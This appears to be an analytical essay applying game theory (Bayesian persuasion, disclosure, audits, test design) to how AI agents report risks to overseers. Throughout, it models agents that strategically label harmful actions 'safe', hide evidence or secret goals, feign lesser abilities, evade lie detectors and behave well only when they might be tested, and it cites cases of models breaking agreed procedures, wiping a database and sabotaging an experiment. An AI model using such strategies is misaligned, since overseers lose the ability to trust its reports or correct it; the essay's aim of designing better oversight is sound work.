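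*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who publicly chooses how to inform the receiver and then can't distort the result. In its main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the facts. Three in ten defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She would acquit everyone with no evidence and convict 30% with perfect evidence. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows half of those she convicts are innocent.

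An agent that always wants approval is in the prosecutor's position. As in the last section, suppose that one proposal in five is harmful, the agent knows which, and the overseer has H = 0.05. The agent commits to calling every harmless action "safe", along with a share x of the harmful ones. It wants x to be as high as possible without making the overseer reject the label, so it sets

0.2x / (0.2x + 0.8) = 0.05,

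which gives x = 0.21. The overseer approves 84% of all proposals, more than the 80% that would go ahead if the agent told the truth. Without the commitment, the overseer would ignore the labels and block everything.

These labels are informative. A warning means that harm is certain, and a reassurance lowers the chance of harm from 20% to 5%. But they don't improve the overseer's payoff. In a thousand proposals, the overseer gains 800 in total from the harmless ones and loses 19 on each of the 42 harmful ones that get through. The total is about zero, which is what the overseer would get by blocking everything.

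Kamenica and Gentzkow show that both features are typical. The receiver is certain she is choosing correctly when she takes the action the sender likes least, and she is generally indifferent between actions when the sender has persuaded her. They also prove that no other form of communication gives the sender a better result, so 84% is the most approval this agent could get by talking.

If only 2% of proposals were harmful, the overseer would approve everything by default. The agent's best rule would then be to reveal nothing, since a warning could only lead the overseer to reject a proposal it would otherwise have approved.

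Commitment also doesn't help the overseer when the agent would refuse some risks itself. Take the earlier overseer with H = 0.3 and an agent with A = 0.7, where every risk between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Cheap talk fails because the actions the agent calls "safe" are too risky on average. With commitment, the agent would promise to call only risks up to 0.6 "safe", lowering their average to exactly 0.3. The overseer would approve them but gain nothing. If A were 0.5, cheap talk would already give the agent every decision it wants, so it would have no reason to commit to anything else. In the approve-or-block model, the agent's commitment never gives the overseer more than the best cheap-talk equilibrium does.

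Kamenica and Gentzkow describe several settings where people can commit in this way. American law obliges prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals accept a randomised trial only if the researchers registered its design before enrolling any patients. A school can adopt a coarse grading policy and apply it to every student. The nearest equivalent for an agent would be a published program that the agent can't alter and that converts its assessment into a label.

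In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) asked how much a receiver can gain when a committed sender reports on several things at once. The receiver guesses each digit in a string of ones and zeros and scores a point for each correct guess. The sender knows the string and wants the receiver to guess 1 as often as possible. If 1 stands for "safe", the game describes an agent submitting a batch of actions to an overseer with a tolerance of 0.5.

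A report can provably remove at most half of the overseer's expected mistakes. An overseer who would judge eight actions out of ten correctly without a report can expect to judge at most nine correctly with one. Guessing without a report gets at least half the actions right on average, so a report can raise the expected share of correct judgments by at most half, from 50% to 75%.

The proof uses a strategy that is always available to the agent, which is to show the overseer the true string and a decoy drawn at random from the same distribution, without revealing which is which. Wherever either string has a 1, the true string has at least a half chance of having a 1, so the overseer guesses 1. The agent's best rule must produce at least as many guesses of 1 as this strategy, and the more often the overseer guesses 1, the less accurate the overseer can be.

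If the actions' risks are independent, the overseer gains nothing, because the agent can blur its report on each action separately. When the risks are correlated, a message about one action also carries information about the others, and some of that information can help the overseer. Yachbes and Tardos found a case with six actions where the score rises by 26%, so the largest possible rise is between 26% and 50%. These figures are best cases for the overseer, because when several rules suit the agent equally well, the calculation assumes the one the overseer would prefer.

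### When the overseer commits

An overseer who can only approve or block also gains nothing from committing. The agent will send whichever report is most likely to bring the decision it wants, so the overseer can only block everything, approve everything or approve whatever the agent would approve. The overseer can already get the best of these three through cheap talk. If the agent wants approval at any risk, the overseer can only block everything or approve everything.

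Commitment is far more useful when the response is a matter of degree. In the testing example, where the agent wants three fewer hours than the overseer (b = 0.12), letting the agent choose the hours gave a loss of 0.0144, compared with 0.035 for the best labels. The overseer can reduce the loss further by setting a minimum number of hours.

The economist Wouter Dessein found in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that a principal prefers delegating to a better-informed agent over communicating with it, unless the conflict between them is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the testing example, the loss from delegation is b². In the earlier formula for the loss with N labels, the second term alone, b²(N² − 1)/3, is at least b² when there are two or more labels. Delegation therefore beats talk whenever the bias is small enough for talk to convey anything. It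 remains better than having no report until b reaches about 0.29, or just over seven hours.

Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, prove that the best response rule of any kind, including rules that use chance, is delegation with one limit. For an agent that wants less testing, the limit is a minimum equal to the disagreement itself, here three hours. Agents with risks above 0.24 still choose three hours too few. Those with lower risks all get the minimum, which is too much for some and too little for others but correct on average. The overseer's loss is

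b²(1 − 2b) + 2b × b²/3 = b² − 4b³/3,

or 0.0121 when b = 0.12. (The figure for full delegation lets the agent choose a negative number of hours when the risk is tiny. If it has to stop at zero, the loss is 0.0132.)

This works only if the overseer keeps to the bargain. When the agent asks for seven hours, it reveals a risk of 0.40, and the overseer would then prefer to run ten. If overseers did that, agents would expect it and ask for less, and their reports would be cheap talk again. Dessein similarly finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

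That conclusion may not hold when the agent could erase a database. The calculation assumes that the agent knows the risk, that the overseer knows the agent's bias, and that losses grow with the square of the error. The second assumption is not crucial. If the overseer sets a three-hour minimum but the agent wants 7.5 hours less testing, the loss rises from 0.012 to 0.062, which is still less than the 0.073 an overseer would lose by making the same mistake while responding to LOW and HIGH labels. But if a single error could do more harm than all the testing ever prevents, squared losses are the wrong measure, and the case for giving up the veto fails.

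### A go-between that adds false alarms

Some overseers can't hand over the decision, perhaps because the law or a contract makes them responsible for it. Goltsman and colleagues show that they may still do better with a go-between, a neutral party that hears the agent's report and makes a recommendation the overseer is free to ignore. The go-between helps by adding noise. Passing on or shortening the report would add nothing, since the agent could do that itself.

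Suppose the agent wants 7.5 hours less testing than the overseer (b = 0.3). Two labels can convey information only if b is below 1/4, so the agent's direct reports convey nothing. Now suppose a simple program relays the agent's label. It always passes on HIGH but randomly changes 13% of LOW labels to HIGH. The agent uses HIGH for risks above 0.87.

Because some HIGH labels are false alarms, the overseer responds to HIGH with 17.5 hours of testing, rather than the 23.3 hours it would use without the false alarms. It responds to LOW with 10.8 hours. An agent with a risk of 0.87 wants 14.2 hours, halfway between 10.8 and 17.5, so agents with greater risks now prefer to report HIGH. The milder response to HIGH makes them willing to warn honestly, and the overseer's loss falls from 0.083 to 0.070.

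The lowest loss that any go-between can achieve is b(1 − b)/3, for biases up to 1/2. The arrangements compare as follows:

| Disagreement | Direct labels | Go-between | Agent decides | Agent decides, with a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (b = 0.04) | 0.0132 | 0.0128 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 |
| 3 hours (b = 0.12) | 0.0352 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 | 0.0121 |
| 5 hours (b = 0.20) | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
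| 7.5 hours (b = 0.30) | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

At three hours the go-between's advantage is too small to show. Goltsman and colleagues prove that when b is below 1/8, a two-stage conversation between the agent and the overseer can match the best go-between. When b is between 1/8 and 1/2, no conversation of limited length can match it. Above 1/2, nothing helps, and the overseer should fix the response in advance.

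Using the go-between is itself a form of commitment, because the overseer must not look at the agent's original label. If the software kept that label and a worried developer looked it up before deciding, the agent would learn to expect 23.3 hours after HIGH and would stop using HIGH. It may also be hard to persuade a safety team to falsify warnings, especially when delegation with a minimum does better in every row of the table.

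### Promising not to penalise warnings

An overseer can also commit to how they treat the agent after a warning. Suppose a warning brings the agent a penalty beyond the lost approval, such as a lower score or tighter permissions. In the approve-or-block model, going ahead is worth A − θ to the agent. If a warning gets the action blocked but carries a penalty of k, the agent will warn only when θ is above A + k, so the penalty has the same effect as a higher tolerance.

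In the earlier example of rare harm, an agent that shared the overseer's tolerance of 10% gave 135 warnings per thousand actions. With a penalty of 0.10, the same agent would give only 14 and achieve a third of the possible gain, even though its preferences match the overseer's exactly.

A promise not to penalise warnings removes the problem only if the agent believes it. If the agent thinks there is an even chance that the overseer will break the promise, it expects a penalty of 0.05. It then gives 46 warnings and achieves 69% of the gain.

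AI systems have good reason to doubt such promises. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that people routinely lie to AI systems when testing them, and that developers have extensive control over what the systems see and believe. According to *Being honest with AIs*, a system offered payment for revealing evidence about its alignment might suspect that the offer is another experiment and that the payment will never come.

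Forethought discusses a proposal by Lukas Finnveden that AI companies publish a policy stating when they intend to be honest with their systems. *Being honest with AIs* recommends that companies avoid deceiving AI systems about matters on which they may later want to make honest deals. Both proposals would limit testing, because a company can't test its models in the usual way in areas where it can't deceive them.

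A developer can support the promise in more practical ways. It can keep warnings out of the data used to score the agent, and have them read by someone who doesn't decide the agent's permissions. These rules matter even if the agent has no beliefs about promises, because an agent whose training never lowered its reward for an honest warning has had less opportunity to learn to withhold one.

### Whether training is a commitment

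A deployed model's weights usually stay the same from one report to the next, so in a sense its reporting rule is fixed before it sees any particular action. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as commitment. Hasani Balyani and colleagues treat language models as cheap talkers because, they argue, a model speaks after it has seen the relevant facts and "cannot commit to an externally verified signaling policy". The eight models they studied mostly announced the true state plus their bias.

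Shin (2026) takes the opposite view in *The Compliance Gap*, arguing that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for text that people prefer, shapes what the model says into a persuasive signal of the kind Kamenica and Gentzkow describe. On this account, a model that falsely agrees to follow instructions is succeeding at the persuasion it was trained for rather than babbling.

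Shin's evidence comes from experiments on whether models follow a procedure they have agreed to. In the basic task, a model had to check 50 files one at a time but also had a tool for reading them in batches. With no added emphasis in the prompt, none of six models followed the procedure in any of 60 sessions, though they agreed to it at least 90% of the time. In all ten of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure and then used the batch tool.

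The behaviour was easy to change. When Shin removed the batch tool, compliance rose from 0% to 75%, and a single correcting message fixed the behaviour in all 30 sessions. An explicit ban on batch reading brought Claude Sonnet 4 to 100%, though GPT-4o stayed at zero. Models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time when asked to, but masked personal data before analysing it only 4% of the time. Shin attributes the difference to training that rewards detailed explanations and ignores the order of steps. That is plausible, but the experiments didn't vary the reward, and models may also comply more often because recording a reason only requires writing a little more text.

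The results don't fit Bayesian persuasion very well. In Bayesian persuasion, a "yes" has to be true often enough for an informed listener to act on it. In the basic task, the models nearly always agreed and never complied, so a user who knew this would learn nothing from a "yes". Users who believe it are credulous, in the sense used earlier, rather than persuaded by a rule they understand. Small changes in wording or tools can also move compliance from 0% to 100%, which makes it hard for a user to know which rule applies.

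A fixed rule is not enough for the agent to benefit from commitment. The rule must also be the one a committed agent would choose, and ordinary training may not find it. The agent in the earlier example calls 21% of harmful actions "safe". If training scores each action separately and the overseer's trust stays constant, the agent always gets approval for calling a harmful action "safe" and never for warning about it. Training will then push the 21% upwards, and an overseer who eventually notices will block everything.

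*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes a training method with this structure. Reinforcement learning rewards the sender for moving the receiver's decision in the sender's favour, while the receiver's policy stays fixed. The outcome would be different if a company released several versions of an agent, let users learn how far to trust each one, and kept the version with the most approvals after six months. The company would then in effect be making the commitment, and the procedure would favour the version that lies 21% of the time.

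The overseer must also know the rule. Users rarely see a model's reporting rule written down, so they must infer it from examples. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) finds that rules designed for a receiver who already knows them do worse with one who has to learn them from samples. In the paper's safety example, the better rule used fewer signals and made the right response to each one more distinct.

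The overseer can benefit greatly from having to learn the rule. Suppose it examines 100 past actions that the agent called "safe", and accepts the label from then on only if five or fewer did harm. An agent whose "safe" labels are wrong exactly 5% of the time fails this test in 38% of cases, while one whose labels are wrong 2% of the time passes in 98% of cases. On average, the agent with the 5% error rate gets 52% of its proposals approved, and the agent with the 2% error rate gets 80%. The agent therefore has to leave a margin for bad luck, and this gains the overseer about 480 per thousand proposals instead of nothing.

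Commitment can also be partial. Frechette (2017) presented a laboratory game in which the sender announces a reporting rule, then learns the facts and may secretly revise the rule. The message follows the announced rule with probability ρ, and the revised one otherwise. When messages are unverifiable, the game is cheap talk at ρ = 0 and Bayesian persuasion at ρ = 1.

If an agent that always wants approval announces that it will tell the truth, it will still call everything "safe" when it revises its rule, so it misreports a share 1 − ρ of harmful actions. With one harmful proposal in five and H = 0.05, the overseer can accept its reassurances only if ρ is at least 0.79. The same threshold applies to the probability that an agent is honest, because the overseer can't tell a usually truthful agent from one that is probably truthful. For a trained agent, ρ is roughly the share of cases in which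 the habits it learned in training still hold.

### When miscalibration is costly

*Costly Miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) shows that a penalty can take the place of commitment. The sender forecasts probabilities and is penalized when they differ from how often the outcomes occur. Its forecasts are calibrated if, for example, 5% of the actions it gives a 5% risk of harm do harm. When the penalty is high enough, the sender can do as well as if it had committed to a rule. When the penalty is low, the sender uses more distinct forecasts and the receiver responds to them less.

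In the running example, the agent attaches a forecast of 5% to 842 actions in every thousand, 42 of which are harmful. Adding another harmful action to this group wins one more approval, but it raises actual harm by 1 and forecast harm by only 0.05, an excess of 0.95. If the agent loses more than 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 approvals for each unit of excess harm, it will stop at 42 harmful actions even if it has promised nothing.

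The overseer still gains nothing. The agent's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but it has chosen them to exactly match the highest risk the overseer will accept. An agent that gave every proposal a 20% risk would be perfectly calibrated too. Good calibration doesn't show that an agent's reports are useful.

The overseer can gain more by scoring each forecast separately. Suppose the agent loses w times the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, where harm counts as 1 and no harm as 0. The agent then loses 0.9025w if it forecasts 5% for a harmful action, and nothing if it honestly forecasts 100%. If w is above 1.11, the penalty is larger than the value of the approval, and the agent does best by telling the truth about every action. The overseer would then gain the full 800 per thousand. Any such penalty requires somebody to find out what the action did, or what it would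 have done if the overseer had allowed it.

### Training models to report on themselves

A developer who wants honest reports can try to train the agent to report truthfully, whatever the facts turn out to be. The developer, who shares the overseer's interests, then makes the commitment. If the training worked completely, the overseer in the running example would gain 800 per thousand proposals.

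Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried a simple version with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned the model on 770 short conversations in which the user asks a factual question, the model answers correctly or incorrectly, and the user asks whether the answer was true. In every conversation, the model answers the second question honestly.

They then gave the model long tasks with a secret goal and an instruction never to reveal it. In one, it had to book flights for a group of visitors while secretly using only American Airlines, whose flights were far more expensive. In another, it arranged a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside address. Afterwards the researchers asked whether it had hidden goals and scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of hidden goals found with the share of admissions that were correct. The original model always denied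 having a secret goal and scored 0, while the trained model scored 0.98. When questioned further, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task, and the original model revealed none.

The trained model also falsely confessed to a secret goal in up to 1% of the cases where it had none. Even at this low rate, if only one agent in a thousand had such a goal, about ten admissions in eleven could be false, though a denial would be much more reliable.

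The trained model was as likely as before to carry out the secret goal and to go undetected by a monitoring model. It also became less obedient. When the developer's instructions conflicted with a user's request, it followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72%. The order to keep the goal secret was a developer's instruction, so some of the confessions may reflect weaker obedience rather than greater honesty. Li and colleagues think this probably contributed but wasn't the main cause. They also tested a separate trained copy that answered questions about the unmodified model's work. This avoids the side effects on the agent, but the copy revealed fewer details and was easier to mislead with a false cover story.

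Another of their experiments bears directly on risk reports. They took difficult questions that the model consistently got wrong and trained it to say that its answers were false. The model believed those answers, and the training did little for its honesty elsewhere. When they instead trained it to report what it believed, much of the benefit returned. This kind of training teaches a model to disclose its beliefs, so it can't correct an agent that has convinced itself that the risk is low, as Mythos 5 seems to have done with its target.

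*Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Wang and others, compared several methods in five settings where models state things they believe to be false. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%. Training on self-reports alone raised it to 52%. The researchers also tried to create a section of the output where the model would always be honest, but this worked no better than making the model more honest in general.

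If those rates applied to an agent's harmful proposals, an overseer with H = 0.05 could accept the reassurances of an agent that admits 27% of harmful actions only if fewer than 7% of its proposals were harmful. For an agent that admits 65%, the limit would rise to 13%. That is a useful gain, but the limit is still well below the 20% of proposals that are harmful in the running example.

It is unclear which kind of training data works best. Li and colleagues found that the model had to learn to make the false answers itself. When they trained it only to admit errors that someone else had put into the conversation, it revealed no details of its secret goals. But in a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li report that off-policy honesty training, which uses answers the model didn't produce itself, generalises better. They also found that the original method makes a model get more questions wrong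 when the questions resemble those in its training, and an overseer would not want an agent that reports more honestly but is less reliable.

How new the situation is also matters. Li and colleagues' model had never encountered a secret goal in training, so its honesty extended to a situation quite different from those it was trained on. But the goals were written in its instructions, where it could easily find them, and its only known reason to hide them was that it had been told to. An agent might find it harder to describe a goal it acquired in training, and might resist disclosing it more.

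Lie detectors, which score a model's statements for signs of deception, have also had trouble with new situations. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025), which Anthropic cites on its Alignment Science Blog, found that detectors fail to generalise from one type of lie to another. The detectors may have learned the wrong features because they were trained on lies that the models hadn't produced themselves. Anthropic adds that even a reliable detector can judge only what a model asserts, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

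## Checking the report: evidence, audits and outcomes

If an agent leaves a danger out of its report, an overseer can still learn something by asking for evidence that the action is safe. An agent with such evidence would normally show it, so a failure to show any suggests that there may be a danger.

### What silence means

Suppose the agent has the log of a trial run on a copy of the database, and anyone who reads the log learns the migration's exact risk. The agent can withhold the log but can't alter it. As before, the overseer wants 25θ hours of testing, and every risk between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This agent always wants as little testing as possible, so its risk labels would be worthless.

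If the overseer ordered 12.5 hours whenever there was no log, every agent with a risk below 0.5 would show its log to get less testing. The silent agents would have an average risk of 0.75, so the overseer should order 18.75 hours for them. Agents with risks between 0.5 and 0.75 would then show their logs too, which would raise the average risk of the silent agents to 0.875. This would continue until the overseer treated silence as certain harm and every agent showed its log.

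Economists call this unravelling. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), Grossman and Milgrom showed in 1981 that it leads to full disclosure if the sender can prove any true claim.

When an agent withholds evidence, the overseer has to assume whatever the agent would least like them to believe, which is sometimes that the risk is low. An agent that wants an action stopped, as Gemini did when it sabotaged an experiment, would hide evidence that the action is safe, so its silence should count as a sign of low risk. An overseer who doesn't know whether the agent wants the action to go ahead or be stopped can't tell what its silence means.

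### Proving no more than necessary

An overseer who can only approve or block may learn much less. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2022) studies a sender that can prove any true statement, however vague, to a receiver with only a few possible responses. Full disclosure is still an equilibrium, but there are others.

Suppose an overseer has H = 0.3 and an agent always wants approval. Whenever it can, the agent proves that an action's risk is at most 0.6. Actions within this limit have an average risk of 0.3, so the overseer can approve them. If the risk is higher, the agent can't prove that statement, and proving the exact risk wouldn't help. The agent gets approval for 60% of its actions, and the overseer gains nothing. Under full disclosure, the overseer would approve 30% and gain 0.045. The agent does as well as it would by committing to a reporting rule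 in advance.

With three responses, the agent's evidence can mix very different risks. Suppose the overseer lets an action run freely if its average risk is at most 0.25, restricts its permissions if the average is between 0.25 and 0.5, and otherwise blocks it. The agent values a restricted run half as much as a free one. When I turn the main example of Shishkin and colleagues round in this way, the agent's best equilibrium looks like this:

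| Risk | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.31 | Runs freely |
| 0.31 to 0.69 | Runs with restrictions |
| 0.69 to 0.75 | Runs freely |
| Above 0.75 | Blocked |

A migration with a 70% chance of doing harm gets more freedom than one with a 40% chance, because the agent proves only that the risk lies in one of the two ranges where actions can run freely. The safe actions in those ranges bring the average risk down to 25%.

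An overseer can prevent vague proofs from undermining full disclosure by assuming the worst that each proof allows. If the agent proves that the risk is at most 0.6, the overseer treats it as 0.6. An agent with a lower risk then has to prove a tighter limit, which restores full disclosure. It may be simpler to require the complete log every time and refuse any summary.

### When there may be no evidence

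Unravelling also depends on the overseer knowing that the evidence exists. Dye (1985) asked in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* why managers are reluctant to reveal information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) explain in *Random Disclosure Costs* that a manager in Dye's model who has no information can't prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore pretend to have none.

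Suppose an agent has a log with probability p, and hides it if the risk is above some level t. The silent agents are those without a log, whose average risk is 0.5, and those hiding a log, whose average risk is (1 + t)/2. An agent with a risk of exactly t must be indifferent between showing its log and staying silent, so t must equal the average risk of all the silent agents:

t = (1 − pt²) / (2(1 − pt)).

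This simplifies to pt² − 2t + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is

t = (1 − √(1 − p))/p.

| Chance p that the agent has a log | Risks it hides | Overseer's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Above 0.59 | 0.057 |
| 0.75 | Above 0.67 | 0.037 |
| 0.90 | Above 0.76 | 0.019 |
| 0.99 | Above 0.91 | 0.003 |

At p = 0.75, the overseer responds to silence with 16.7 hours of testing, which is too little for every agent hiding a log and too much for most agents without one. If every agent with a log showed it, the loss would be 0.021 instead of 0.037.

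The burden of producing evidence has a similar effect. Suppose every agent can produce a log but dislikes doing so as much as 2.5 extra hours of testing. Agents with risks above 0.8 will then stay silent. If the log also exists only three-quarters of the time, agents will hide risks above 0.56.

Bertomeu and colleagues combine the two problems by giving each sender a private cost of disclosure, which is infinite for a sender without evidence. They fitted the model to earnings forecasts published by company managers and found that the costs seem to vary widely between firms. Many of the forecasts were bad news, which the older models can't explain. So an agent may disclose evidence even when it is bad, and may stay silent only because its cost of disclosure is high.

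Unlike investors, an overseer of an AI agent can use software outside the agent's control to record whether a trial run took place, so an agent that never ran one can prove it. The software could also run the trial itself for every proposal.

The record should cover every trial, not just the one the agent chooses to show. If a migration fails half the time, an agent that runs it five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one clean log, so an overseer who sees only that log would learn almost nothing about how reliable the migration is.

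### Readers who trust silence too much

Even when the evidence certainly exists, the overseer has to be suspicious enough when the agent doesn't disclose it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with people in a simple laboratory game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what senders withheld. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and those who withheld more expected receivers to act in ways that made withholding worthwhile.

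In the testing example, an overseer who treated silence as uninformative would order 12.5 hours of tests for an agent that showed no log. Every agent with a risk above 0.5 would then hide its log, and those migrations would need 18.75 hours on average. The overseer may never notice the average shortfall of 6.25 hours, because most of the migrations that needed more testing won't fail in any one week.

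Overseers need feedback to learn to distrust a missing log, but they usually find out what was in it only if somebody investigates. A developer could instead have the software stop for human review whenever a log is missing, as OpenHands' default policy already does when the agent leaves the risk field blank. The reviewer would still have to know that a missing log is a bad sign.

### When an agent says it couldn't have known

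After an accident, an agent may say that it could not have recognised the danger. The agent that wiped the live database, for example, could say that the live and scratch addresses looked alike to it. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that testing can refute an agent's claim to see more differences than it does, but not a claim to see fewer.

Suppose the agent says it can tell live addresses from scratch ones. The overseer gives it one of each, in otherwise identical tasks, and asks which is which. If the two look the same to the agent, its answer can't depend on which one it has seen. It might guess both correctly once, but it is very unlikely to do so ten times in a row.

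If the agent says it can't tell them apart, the same test can't show whether that's true. Although an agent can't respond to a difference it doesn't detect, one that does detect the difference can easily ignore it and give the same answer to both. The problem in Dye's model comes from the claim to have no evidence. This is also a claim to know less, so a clever agent can keep it up under questioning.

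Mahran also shows that an overseer can make matters worse by treating a failed test as a sign of concealment. An honest agent that misses some distinctions will fail thorough testing. An agent that hides its extra abilities can pass by performing exactly at the overseer's level, so the overseer would accuse only the honest agent.

These proofs concern an agent's ability to tell inputs apart, but an agent can recognise a live address without knowing how likely its action is to damage the database. They also assume that a concealing agent can imitate a less able one perfectly. A real agent might fail at this, because it would have to remember which mistakes the less able one makes and make them consistently.

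Records that the agent doesn't control can help where questions and tests can't. Mahran finds that if an overseer checks the agent's account against such records, the agent can hide only those differences that appear in none of the other records. For example, a file-access log may show that the agent opened the configuration file where a comment marks the address as live. That rules out the excuse that the agent never had the information, though it doesn't prove that the agent understood the comment.

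Even an honest agent can't report a mistake it hasn't noticed. If it has confused one database with another, asking "What might you have missed?" won't reveal the error, so someone who can tell the two databases apart has to check.

### How many reassurances to audit

An audit is an independent check of a reassurance before the action runs. The overseer needn't check every one. Suppose a lie gains the agent 1 if nobody catches it, and costs it 4 if somebody does. If the overseer catches a share x of lies, a lie is worth

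(1 − x) − 4x = 1 − 5x,

which is zero at x = 0.2. If an audit detects 80% of the lies it examines, the overseer must audit 0.2/0.8 = 25% of reassurances, or very slightly more.

If audits deter the agent from lying, they find nothing, and the overseer has less reason to continue them. Suppose each audit takes 1 unit of effort and a harmful action that gets through does damage equivalent to 50 units. If a share f of reassurances are false, an audit saves 0.8 × 50f = 40f units on average. When f is below 2.5%, that is less than the effort the audit takes. An overseer who hasn't committed to auditing will stop once lies are rarer than that, and the agent will then start lying again.

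In equilibrium, the overseer audits a quarter of reassurances at random and 2.5% of reassurances are false. If one proposal in five is harmful, the agent is lying about roughly one harmful proposal in ten. (This assumes that finished tasks are valuable enough for the overseer to keep approving.)

An overseer who commits to auditing just over 25% of reassurances loses about 0.25 per reassurance to auditing, and no lies get through. Without commitment, the overseer loses the same 0.25 to auditing and another 1.00 on average to missed lies, for a total loss five times as large.

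A harsher penalty doesn't reduce the number of lies in this equilibrium. If the agent loses 9 instead of 4 when a lie fails, the overseer needs to audit only 12.5% of reassurances, but auditing still isn't worthwhile when fewer than 2.5% of them are false. To reduce lying, the overseer needs better or cheaper audits. If each audit cost 0.2, the share of false reassurances would fall to 0.5%.

### What a penalty is for an AI

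It is unclear how an AI agent could lose 4, because it has no wages to forfeit and a developer who shuts it down can start an identical copy a minute later.

If the overseer's only response to a lie it catches is to block the action, the agent loses nothing by lying, because the overseer would also have blocked the action if the agent had told the truth. Audits still stop some harmful actions, but they don't deter the agent from trying unless detection is certain. To deter it, the overseer must take away something the agent wants and would otherwise have kept, such as broader permissions for the rest of the task. Losing those permissions won't deter an agent that has no use for them.

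A developer can also subtract points in training when an audit exposes a lie. Unlike deterrence, this can work even if the agent doesn't fear the penalty or know about it. The training makes whatever behaviour led to the penalty less likely in later versions, but it doesn't correct lies that the audits miss. An audit that catches 80% of lies might catch every lie about deleted data and none about leaked passwords, and a developer who trained on its findings would end up with an agent that lies only about leaked passwords.

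Lie detectors could reduce the work that audits require, but they carry the same danger. Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training a model with a lie detector can make it more honest or teach it to evade the detector, depending on how the training is done.

A detector also flags some true reassurances, and these mistakes can outnumber its correct flags. Suppose it flags 80% of false reassurances and 5% of true ones. If 2.5% of reassurances are false, then 71% of its flags are wrong, and a developer who penalised every flag would mostly be penalising honest reports. It seems better to use the flags to choose which reports to audit. The overseer would then have to check only 7% of reassurances to examine 80% of the false ones, at least until the agent learned to write false reassurances that the detector doesn't flag. To delay that, the developer could keep the detector's scores out of training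 and also audit a few unflagged reports.

### Judging an agent by its precautions

An overseer might avoid an audit by watching what the agent does. If the agent makes three backups before a migration, it presumably thinks the migration is dangerous.

*Auditing, Disclosure, and Verification in Decentralized Decision Problems* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2016) studies two people who make decisions one after the other. The first knows the facts, acts on them and sends a message. The second can look at that action, pay a tiny amount to check the facts directly, or promise in advance to rely on the message alone. The paper finds that the second person never pays to check the facts. If the first person expected a direct check, they would have no reason to disguise anything and would do what they liked best. Their action would then reveal the facts, so the second person would look at the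 action instead because that is cheaper.

When the overseer relies on the agent's action to judge the risk, the agent has a reason to distort that action. Suppose the agent decides how many hours to spend on precautions, and the overseer then decides how many to spend on testing. The overseer wants 25θ hours at each stage, where θ is the risk, and the agent wants three hours less at each. If the overseer ignores the agent's precautions, they will be three hours short. If the overseer uses them to estimate the risk, the agent cuts them further to make the migration look safer. In the equilibrium that reveals the risk, the precautions are six hours short. The overseer can allow for this and order the right amount of testing, but that doesn't restore the missing hours of precautions.

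| Disagreement | Loss if the overseer looks at the precautions | Loss if the overseer relies on labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| 3 hours | 0.058 | 0.050 |

These losses cover both stages but don't account for the ends of the scale. At three hours, the overseer does better by promising not to look. Anderlini and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the disagreement is large enough and the first person leans the same way on both decisions. When each person is biased only about their own decision, the second person chooses to look.

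An overseer who responds to backups by ordering more testing may teach a bold agent to skip the backups. A developer can avoid this by having the software make a backup before every migration, so that the overseer can no longer infer anything about the risk from a backup.

### Tests that look like real work

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study what a developer can learn about an agent it cannot punish. The developer can only test the agent and then decide whether to deploy it. If the agent can recognise a test, the test cannot distinguish an honest agent from a dishonest one, because both will behave well during it.

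They suppose instead that the tests look exactly like the real task and that the agent remembers nothing from one to the next. This is feasible with AI, since a developer can restart the same model as often as they like. The dishonest agent gains R if it misbehaves in the real task, loses 1 if it behaves well there, and gets nothing if the developer never deploys it. The developer runs N tests and deploys the agent only if it behaves well in all of them.

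The agent can't tell which occasion is real, so it has to behave well with the same probability, g, every time. Its expected payoff is

gᴺ((1 − g)R − g).

If it always misbehaves, the developer never deploys it. If it always behaves well, it reaches the real task but does what it didn't want to do. Its best choice lies in between:

g = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

With R = 3, the results are as follows.

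| Number of tests | Chance of good behaviour each time | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 71.4% | 0.1% |

With more tests, the agent behaves better in each one, but it also has more chances to fail. A developer who starts with a 50% estimate that the agent is dishonest will lower it to about 2% after the agent passes ten tests. Even a dishonest agent that passed all ten would behave well in the real task about two-thirds of the time, so the chance of harm is about 0.7%.

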